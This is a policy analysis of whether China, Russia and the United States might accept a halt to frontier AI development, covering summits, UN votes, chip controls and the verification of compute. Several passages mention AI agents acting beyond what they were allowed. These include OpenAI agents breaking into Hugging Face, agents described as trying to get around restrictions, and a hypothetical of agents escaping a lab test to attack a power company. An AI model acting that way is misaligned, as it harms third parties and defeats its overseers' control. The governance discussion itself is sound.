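These lines restrict what a system may do, so a company could train a very large model without crossing any of them. They might still stop development in practice, because a developer that could not show its next model was safe would have to wait. The scientists support something close to a halt before superintelligence is reached, but without a limit on computing power.

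Zeng goes further. He signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, and in April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI says that Zeng, Yao and Xue have all expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. It quotes Zeng and Yao clearly saying so, but it quotes Xue only complaining that existing agreements are fragmented. Xue did sign the Beijing red lines, however.

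It is hard to judge how much influence these people have. Xi sent Yao a public letter in 2024 praising his work as a teacher, and Xue's committee advises the government directly. The state allows them to warn foreigners about extinction, so the subject is probably not taboo. But the state also benefits when they make China look responsible, and it has not adopted their red lines as law. The government has probably heard the case for a halt from them, but their views are only weak evidence that it agrees.

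### Would a pause help China or hold it back?

Trump has claimed that only China is pleased by the campaign against AI and data centres, according to the article reprinted by Sina. Chinese experts say a slowdown is a plot to keep China behind. Both claims could be true because they refer to different pauses.

Suppose that the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones and that both improve at the same rate.

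- If only the United States stops, China draws level after six months and then takes the lead.
- If both stop for a year and then resume, China is still six months behind, and it has spent the year in second place.
- If both continue up to a fixed ceiling that the United States will reach in a year, China arrives after 18 months. From then on, their best models are equally capable for as long as the ceiling holds.

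Beijing would therefore probably like a unilateral American pause best and a joint freeze at today's level least. A ceiling somewhat above today's level falls in between and might appeal to a government that fears both losing the race and losing control.

Even if China and the United States had equally capable models, the United States could run many more copies because it has more chips. A halt that left the chip controls in place would preserve that advantage, which gives China a practical reason to demand equal access to technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts computing power, Beijing will ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (ETV Bharat).

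China has faced a similar choice before, over nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. China, which had not yet built a bomb, called the treaty a fraud and tested its first one the next year. It agreed to stop only in 1996, after 45 tests, when it signed a comprehensive ban. Neither China nor the United States has ratified that ban. The comparison is imperfect because Mao's China was far more isolated than Xi's, but it suggests that Beijing is much more willing to accept a limit once it has the capabilities it thinks it needs.

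### Which kinds of halt China might accept

A ban on all AI research is the limit China is least likely to accept. It would end AI Plus, contradict every national plan since 2017 and take away the technology that Xi offers to developing countries.

China is also very unlikely to accept a training cap as low as the one in MIRI's draft. It would have to give up training new models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and developing better chips of its own, and easier access to American chips and a veto equal to Washington's would hardly make up for that. The draft would also put China and the United States in charge of everyone else, whereas China tells developing countries that the UN should have the central role.

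China is unlikely to accept Amodei's proposed slowdown while he combines it with stricter chip controls. Beijing might consider slowing down if Washington relaxed those controls, although no Chinese official has offered such a trade.

A halt short of superintelligence best fits what China has said and done. It would let the AI Plus program continue, give China time to catch up, and match Xi's demand that people always keep control. Beijing would probably insist that the United States accept the same limit and that chip controls not leave China permanently weaker under it. But a limit high enough to satisfy Beijing could be too high for MIRI, which proposed one below the level of existing models.

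Limits on particular uses of AI, such as in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, are even more likely, but they would not halt development. China could go further by naming an ability that its own laboratories must not build, but it has not yet done so.

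## What Russia has said and done about limits on AI

Vladimir Putin has rejected bans on AI far more openly than any Chinese leader. But he has also said several times that countries will eventually have to agree on rules for AI, so it is not certain that Russia would refuse a halt that others had accepted.

### Putin's speeches

On 1 September 2017, Putin gave a televised lesson from the Yaroslavl region that the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he told them whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He went on to say, in a passage often left out when this line is quoted, that nobody should have a monopoly and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its knowledge,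 as it does with nuclear technology.

In November 2023, eight months after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, Putin spoke at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he spent much of the speech complaining that Western models ignore Russian culture. He also called bans on developing technology "simply impossible", saying that if Russia banned something, it would develop elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) adds his prediction that once countries felt the threat of AI spreading out of control, "a desire to reach agreement will come immediately".

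Putin repeated both points to the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024. He said that AI research could not be stopped, just as gunpowder could not be hidden, but that states would negotiate when humanity felt threatened. He suggested the nuclear treaties of the Cold War as a guide, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Tucker Carlson's Putin interview*.

That November, while taking questions from foreign experts at the Valdai Club's yearly forum, Putin compared AI to nuclear energy, which can be used in power stations or bombs. He said AI was "impossible to prohibit" because competition would always lead to ways around a ban, as quoted in www1.ru's *Russia Must Develop Its Own Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, Says Putin* (2024). The comparison doesn't support him very well, because nuclear technology is also useful and countries compete over it, yet Moscow helped write the treaty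 that has kept most of them from building a bomb.

By November 2025, Putin was speaking mainly about independence from foreign AI. He said Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems" and wanted small nuclear power stations to supply data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*. Mail.ru reports that he thought Russia could rely only on its own AI in some fields, including the work of the intelligence services. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting at which he linked this independence to national defence.

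According to Life.ru, Putin said at Valdai on 1 October 2026 that it would be very good to work out rules for using AI "in good time" and in the interests of all humanity, and that a person must make the final decision. This is a small change from 2023, when he expected agreement only after people had become frightened.

Putin illustrated the danger with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly distrusted a computer warning that five American missiles were on their way. According to the Russian news site RTVI, Putin said things might have turned out differently with AI in Petrov's place.

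Putin's most recent long speech on AI was at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. He withdrew his line about ruling the world, saying that even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He said Russia must not introduce "excessive bans" or try to block technologies, because this was "simply impossible to do", as quoted in TASS's *IN BRIEF*. But he wanted to define the steps that AI agents may not take "without human oversight and participation". He warned that agents were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were trying to get around restrictions, according to TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*.

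### What he rejects when he rejects a ban

Putin's 2023 argument applies only to Russia stopping alone, because falling behind is a danger only if others continue. It leaves open what he would do if the United States and China stopped too. His 2024 argument at Valdai also applies to a joint halt, because it implies that competitors would break any ban.

Interfax's fuller quotation shows that his November 2026 remark was about protecting Russian citizens, companies and infrastructure from criminals who use AI. Such attacks had risen so sharply in October that specialists were calling the month "black October". He was rejecting heavy restrictions at home, and nobody had asked him about a treaty.

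His limits on agents are also domestic, and they would restrict what a finished system may do, not how anyone trains it. In the same speech he proposed legal arrangements for agents to conclude contracts. He wants Russian companies to use agents widely, and clear limits would make that easier.

He said that day that Russia must set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models "ourselves", according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). This is a bigger obstacle to a halt than anything he has said about bans, because an international limit would need common requirements and probably foreign inspectors.

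### Votes at the United Nations

Russia's votes on autonomous weapons are better evidence of its position than the speeches, because Russia had to say yes or no to a text. The resolutions asked for reports and more talks about weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement, but did not ban anything. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on such texts first, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later.

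| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted no with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Four states, including the United States |

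In December 2024, Russia and North Korea were also the only two countries to vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general.

Russian diplomats argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that states have not agreed on a definition, and that such weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also object that the Assembly is duplicating talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and incendiary bombs.

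Russia is outvoted in the Assembly, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so it can block any result there. It has blocked procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. In March 2022, weeks after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to approve the agenda, so the delegates could meet only informally.

Putin's story about Petrov is an argument for keeping people in charge of weapons, and in the same speech he said automated warfare dehumanises mankind, RTVI reports. His diplomats have nevertheless opposed even a request for a report. They may fear that a report would lead to a treaty, and Russia is fighting a war in which automated weapons are useful. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, was finding its own targets using a small Nvidia computer.

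Russia has been less hostile to texts on civilian AI. It let the General Assembly's first general resolution on AI pass without a vote in March 2024, and in July 2026 it signed the treaty founding China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, although Branka Marijan had expected it to sign nothing. Neither text limits what Russia may develop. But when the Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, China's ambassador talked about a stop button, while Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

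So the votes show that Russia resists limits on weapons it is already using. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a cap on huge training runs, because it cannot carry out such runs.

### What Russia has to work with

Sanctions are only part of the reason Russia is behind. The war also prompted many talented scientists to leave, according to Reuters' *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI*. Russia's digital minister said at the end of 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not returned. Dubow (2023), in *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, calls the state of Russian AI "grim" and blames it mostly on Putin's own policies.

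The Russian news agency Regnum writes that Russia is one of the few countries with its own AI models, that it trains them on domestic computing power, and that it offers them to its Eurasian partners. The first claim is true, but the "domestic" computers run mostly on imported chips, and several Russian companies have built models by further training Chinese ones.

Sberbank trained its largest model, GigaChat 3 Ultra, itself and published it in November 2025. The model has 702 billion parameters and uses about 36 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. At that rate, the model would reach 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, after about 4.6 trillion tokens, and developers now often train models of this size on more than 10 trillion. MIRI's cap would therefore probably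 stop Russia's best-known AI project, while a cap set just above today's American models would not affect any Russian company for years.

Putin seems to accept that Russia can't compete at the top. He complained in November 2026 that the most advanced models cost more and more, and doubted that the companies building them would ever earn the money back. According to the newspaper Vzglyad, he said shortages of electricity and complex components were starting to limit the race. He expected cheap, compact models that run on local servers and phones to do much of the work. If he means this, a limit on the largest models would take away little that he is counting on. But he also promised to keep developing large Russian models, because a foreign supplier could "press a button" and everything would stop.

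That fear comes from experience. He reminded the audience that Western software companies stranded their Russian customers when they left the country in 2022. He says less about depending on China for chips and models, although China could also cut off Russia's access.

### Whether a halt needs Russia

A halt might work without Russia at first. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power that has gone into frontier models, and Russia would have trouble continuing alone. Much of its progress comes from following others. If Chinese companies stopped publishing better models, Russian companies would have nothing new to start from.

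Russia would still have some ability to catch up. Suppose it can manage a training run 1% as large as the biggest American one. If better methods keep reducing the computing power needed by two-thirds a year, the estimate MIRI uses, Russia could match today's best American model in a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100). It would probably take longer, since most of those improvements come from the American and Chinese laboratories that a halt would restrict. MIRI is more pessimistic, estimating that a pact between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years, but its estimate allows for every other country as well as Russia.

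Russia could shorten the time by taking in work that other countries had banned. An American or Chinese researcher whose project had become illegal might find a Russian bank or ministry willing to pay for it. The hardware to exceed a low cap like MIRI's would be easy to find, since 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform more than 10^24 operations in about a month. A frontier project needs perhaps 100 times as many chips. Russia could easily supply the electricity, since one of its large reactors produces about six times as much power as the computers need at Huawei's Horinger data centre, which is nearly the size a frontier project requires. But Russia would have to get the chips from China or smuggle them in quantities that would be hard to miss.

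Russia's veto in the UN Security Council matters mainly for enforcement. Countries can sign a treaty without the Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 15 years. At the time, North Korea was supplying Russia with shells for its war in Ukraine. If Russia stayed outside a halt, or profited from someone else's violation, it could do the same to an AI inspectorate that depended on the Council. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this by setting up its own council.

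Russia's nuclear weapons protect it from the military force that MIRI would allow as a last resort. At Valdai in October, Putin said that a direct attack on Russia would immediately raise the question of using every weapon it has, according to RIA Novosti Crimea. Ukraine destroyed or damaged part of Russia's computing power at Sasovo the same month, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The threat is therefore not absolute, but no American president could be sure that Russia would show the same restraint after an American strike.

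### Whether a weak competitor should welcome one

In theory, Russia should want a halt more than the countries leading in AI do, because it cannot win the race and a catastrophe would harm it as much as the winner. If it believes that American AI might one day find its missile submarines, an agreement that stopped American progress would protect it better than any AI Sberbank can build.

Russia's record suggests that it would oppose a halt, and its weakness in AI may be part of the reason. Russian companies benefit when others race, because each new Chinese open-weight model gives them a better model for free. A halt would end that supply. Russian officials also describe their country's lag as temporary, an excuse they would lose if a halt made the lag a rule. Putin sees different dangers from those that supporters of a halt describe. He worries about cyberattacks, foreign values and foreign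 control, and his remedy for the last two is more Russian AI.

Russia's record on arms control also gives little reason for confidence. RIA Novosti Crimea reports that Putin blames the United States for leaving the old agreements and says nobody has answered his offer of new talks. The United States did leave the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles. But Russia suspended New START, the last treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, after refusing to let American inspectors return. The Soviet Union also secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention. A Russian signature would give little assurance without inspections, which Russia has been least willing to accept.

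The one encouraging precedent is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Putin hesitated for years, and some of his advisers attacked the protocol as harmful to the economy. He ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The limit cost Russia nothing, because its emissions had fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed and were far below what the protocol allowed.

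Russia could likewise sign a treaty that set a high ceiling on AI without changing any of its plans. It would probably ask for something in return, and the obvious request is an end to the sanctions on chips. The United States and its allies would be reluctant to agree while those chips might go into weapons used against Ukraine. Russia would also have less bargaining power than in 2004, because an AI treaty could take effect without it.

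China is Russia's main supplier of chips and open models, so it could put more pressure on Russia, but it has been unwilling to cut Russia off over the war in Ukraine. It would have a stronger reason to do so if it had shut down its own AI projects and saw Russia continuing with similar ones.

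## What the United States has said, and the 2026 summits

China is unlikely to stop its own AI projects, or press Russia to stop, while the United States carries on, as President Trump has repeatedly said it will. Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, where Vladimir Putin joined them. By December the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents, but had set no limit on its development.

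### Trump's reasons for refusing

On 26 September, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that "they", presumably people calling for a slowdown, wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead. He put the lead over China at a year to 18 months and did not want to give it away by sharing technology.

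A lead is a good reason not to share technology or stop alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a joint freeze, because the best Chinese models would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Trump's later remarks explain his refusal better. On 20 November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If finishing first brings a prize, a freeze would deny it to the leading country as well. Trump also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

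Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a defensive reason, telling CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Beijing could argue the same about American models, which is how a security dilemma works. Bessent was wrong about where attacks come from, because hackers have also used Anthropic's Claude, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

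Trump went further on 19 November, in a speech to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him crediting AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth" around the world.

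Reports of the speech differ on one important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes from the White House press pool, reports that Trump opposed "any form of robust regulation", with "robust" in place of "globalist". Both versions would exclude a halt and an international regulator, but "robust" would also rule out strict American laws. IANS adds that Trump did not name any rule he planned to withdraw or introduce.

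Around the same time, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. This is compatible with the speech if each country writes and enforces its own rules. A halt would need a common limit and a way for foreigners to check compliance, which is probably what Trump means by "globalist".

He accepts some international agreements on AI. Four days before the speech, according to ANI, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The signatories were friendly countries seeking to strengthen their own position, and China was not among them.

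### Americans who would go slower

Trump's refusal puts him at odds with some of the people who build the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a slower pace two weeks before the remark about brakes, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed with him. But none of them offered to stop alone, and Amodei wanted to keep China behind.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

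An auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, which might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. But these duties do not cap the size or ability of the models a company may train. The accord also binds only American companies, so it gives Beijing no promise to rely on. It could still help a later government that wanted a halt, because auditors already inside the companies would know what the companies were training.

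Polls suggest that Americans would accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults about superhuman AI, and 64% thought that nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for a halt, so the Gallup result is safer to rely on, though Gallup asked about safety rules rather than a halt.

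Neither poll shows what people would want if China continued. About four in five people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans therefore want both safety rules and a lead, and a politician can find support for either. Both polls were taken before the accidents of July 2026, which may have changed some minds.

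Trump's party did badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, which the Los Angeles Times article *‘Making history’: Trump, Putin and Xi meet in unprecedented China summit* calls a "generational rebuke" for him. His opponents in Congress will find it easier to obstruct him than to commit the country to a halt. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators voting must then approve it. Congress could pass a law limiting AI training in the United States, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

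The new Congress may not want such a law anyway. Members of both parties who have pressed the administration on AI and China have mostly asked it to keep more chips out of China. Congress can tighten chip controls without asking American companies to stop AI research, so the parties are more likely to agree on that than on a halt.

### What an incident channel does

The Washington summit in September produced two agreements on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details, CBS News reports. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence",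 but Chinese state media still call it AI.

By November the two governments were still setting up the channel. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group that promotes contact between the two countries, that either side would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

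Some people compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It could help if, for example, AI agents escaped from a test at an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators who traced the attack to the United States would have to decide whether it was deliberate. An American official could use the channel to tell them that it was an accident, which computers the agents were using and what the laboratory was doing to stop them. China could then block the agents and might decide not to retaliate.

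This depends on the laboratory noticing in time. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out. China would also have to believe the message, and it might not, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could use the same channel to call it an accident. Chinese officials would also have to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

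Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If the two sides must report only accidents that have already crossed a border, each government will learn little that its own investigators would not have found. If they must also report dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory, the warnings will come earlier, but companies will be reluctant to reveal their failures to a rival.

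Even a perfect channel would not halt AI research, because a laboratory could report every accident through it and start training a larger model the next day. A halt would also require the two governments to agree on what nobody may build, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

The channel could still be a first step. MIRI, which drafted a treaty for a halt, puts secure communication between governments near the beginning of its plan. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are a precedent. The centres did not limit weapons themselves, but the two governments later used them to send the notices that their missile treaties required. An AI channel could likewise carry notices of large training runs, if the governments using it ever agreed to give them.

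### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed safeguards when they met again on 19 November. Trump told reporters that both thought it good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. When asked what minimal ones would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The next day he called the safeguards "joint guardrails".

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and counting this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that "no major military operation" should begin without a person.

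The two versions differ greatly. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The drones would comply with the second version because a person started the operation, but they would break the first if nobody approved each target. The second version would restrict armies very little, because few commanders would let a machine start a battle. The first could prohibit weapons that several countries, including the United States, are developing. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

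The Chinese account does not show which version is right. Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology "under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026). His statement covers far more than weapons but mentions no military use. The White House did not answer when Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked about the agreement. Without a published text, either government can later choose the interpretation that suits it.

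If the agreement holds in its broader form, it goes beyond the 2024 statement, in which Biden and Xi mentioned only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would still restrict only how militaries use AI. Bessent confirmed this when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead.

The meeting also came three days after BIS restricted renting American chips to Chinese companies. Trump admitted that the rule might "insult" Xi, the Los Angeles Times reports. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that seeking limited cooperation while cutting off China's AI supplies "doesn't set up the conditions for productive dialogue". He has a point, though the two presidents still met and both spoke well of safeguards. The rule probably hurts the prospects for a halt more than those for an incident channel, because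 China can use a channel without falling further behind.

### The three-way meeting

Trump, Xi and Putin then met together for about an hour and a half, the first time that the leaders of the three countries had done so. They issued a short declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. It has four points:

- a commitment to reform the United Nations
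- a plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products
- a warning that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction
- a statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, with a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks

The declaration does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin saying that the text set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, so adding a sentence on human control would have committed the three leaders to very little. They may have left AI out because they could not agree on the wording, or because Washington and Beijing regard it as a matter for the two of them. The second explanation fits Trump's view that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI.

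Putin said the three did talk about AI. He said at a press conference afterwards that everyone had broadly agreed to "pay attention" to some uses of AI so that they would not threaten security, according to the Russian news agency Prime. He did not say which uses. A week later he told Prime and other media that the APEC summit had discussed broad international cooperation in applying AI, which is nearly the opposite of restraining it.

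Putin also claimed at the press conference that Russia had "global advantages" in AI, Prime reports, although his own spokesman had said in July that it could not compete with the leading American language models. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*, an article in the Italian technology press, compares what the three governments wanted and concludes that they reached no agreement on rules or chips. Their accounts of AI at Shenzhen differ as follows:

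| Government | What it reported on limits | What else it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Undefined safeguards, and a person involved in major military operations | To keep its lead |
| China | Cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control | Fewer restrictions on chips, and more say over how the world governs AI |
| Russia | Attention to some uses that could threaten security | Asian partners for its digital services |

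All three accounts concern the use or control of AI, and none of the governments reported any discussion of stopping its development. The accounts are vague enough that they could all be true, so they are poor evidence of agreement. Governments usually discover how much they disagree when they have to write down exact limits.

Putin called the three-way format useful but said the three countries had not agreed to meet regularly. He said there was "at least mutual understanding, if not an agreement" on several important subjects, according to TASS's *Russia-US-China summit and Russia-US relations*. He also thought agreements that countries do not fully carry out were better than none. That may be true of trade, but if one country only partly carried out a halt to AI research, the others could be in danger while still bound by it.

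He also said that American politics can change policy suddenly. Moscow and Beijing could reasonably worry about this before signing a halt. Since 2022 Washington has banned, licensed, taxed and again restricted chip sales to China, and a new president might abandon a predecessor's agreement to stop AI development.

The talks on nuclear weapons also suggest what these governments will accept. China rebuffed calls to slow its nuclear build-up, the Los Angeles Times reports, and the United States had let its last arms control treaty with Russia expire earlier in the year. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Their governments have decades of experience counting missiles and warheads but hardly any measuring each other's AI, so limits on AI would be harder to negotiate even if all three wanted them.

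### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi may have another chance to discuss AI on 14 and 15 December, when the G20 group of large economies meets at Trump's golf resort near Miami. АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would come, and adds that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation. The Romanian article *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reports that on 4 December Trump said only that China and Russia would be represented in some form, and that he did not expect Putin.

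The summit's main topics are cutting regulation, energy security and new technologies. As early as July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cited sources who said that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that Washington did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, partly because it wants to concentrate on its own economic priorities. Trump is unlikely to propose a halt when deregulation is near the top of his agenda, but he and Xi could still define their "minimal" safeguards or decide which incidents they must report.

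## Whether a halt could be verified, and how chip controls affect it

If Trump and Xi agreed to a halt today, neither could reliably check that the other was keeping it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites. But they also assume that governments will want verification enough to pay for it and let inspectors in.

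Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, follow new ones and check what the known ones are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on methods for watching chips and the people who use them. Together, these papers suggest the following picture:

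| Method | What it can reach | How ready it is | What the inspected country gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | In use | Very little |
| Factory and sales records | Nearly all new AI chips | Feasible, but no shared registry exists | Its chip output, customers and stocks |
| Location checks | Connected chips that have the feature | Early use | Where it keeps its computing power |
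| Meters and network devices in data centres | What declared chips are doing | Unproven | Possibly how its developers train models |
| Security features inside chips | The same, in more detail | Some in use, but new ones would take years | The same, with a risk of hidden access |
| Interviews, informants and spies | Anything people know | Ready or nearly so | Whatever else those people know |

### Finding data centres

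Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. A data centre that size usually needs large cooling towers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

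Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100s rests on this one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Searching all of China for a data centre is also much harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large ones may look too ordinary to find unless the analyst already knows where to look. Images are good for following construction but show little of what happens inside. At SpaceX's Colossus, for example, analysts estimated the power capacity from the number of cooling units at 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Aerial photographs did show the site using 35 gas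 turbines when it had been offered permits for 15.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Foreign inspectors would also need the local power company's help. The world has perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 100 to 300 false alarms to investigate.

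A government trying to hide a data centre could probably hide it better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would still leave about a million unaccounted for. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration of clusters above 16 H100s, and enforcing that rule would depend mostly on honest owners, domestic police and informants.

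### Following new chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues that counting chips as they leave the factory is easier than looking for them afterwards. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and Scher thinks about three make nearly all the logic dies. Inspectors could count the dies, follow them through packaging and record the data centre where each finished chip ends up.

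Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a factory for leading chips in secret, because it would be too large and complicated. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the known factories, including the Chinese ones that supply Huawei. A registry that began with new chips would miss the millions already sold.

Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This does not show what the chip is computing. A disconnected chip cannot reply at all, so inspectors would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

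### Checking what known chips are doing

A developer could declare each training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen steps, compare the results, and use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing done. Other devices could monitor the traffic between chips, which exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions.

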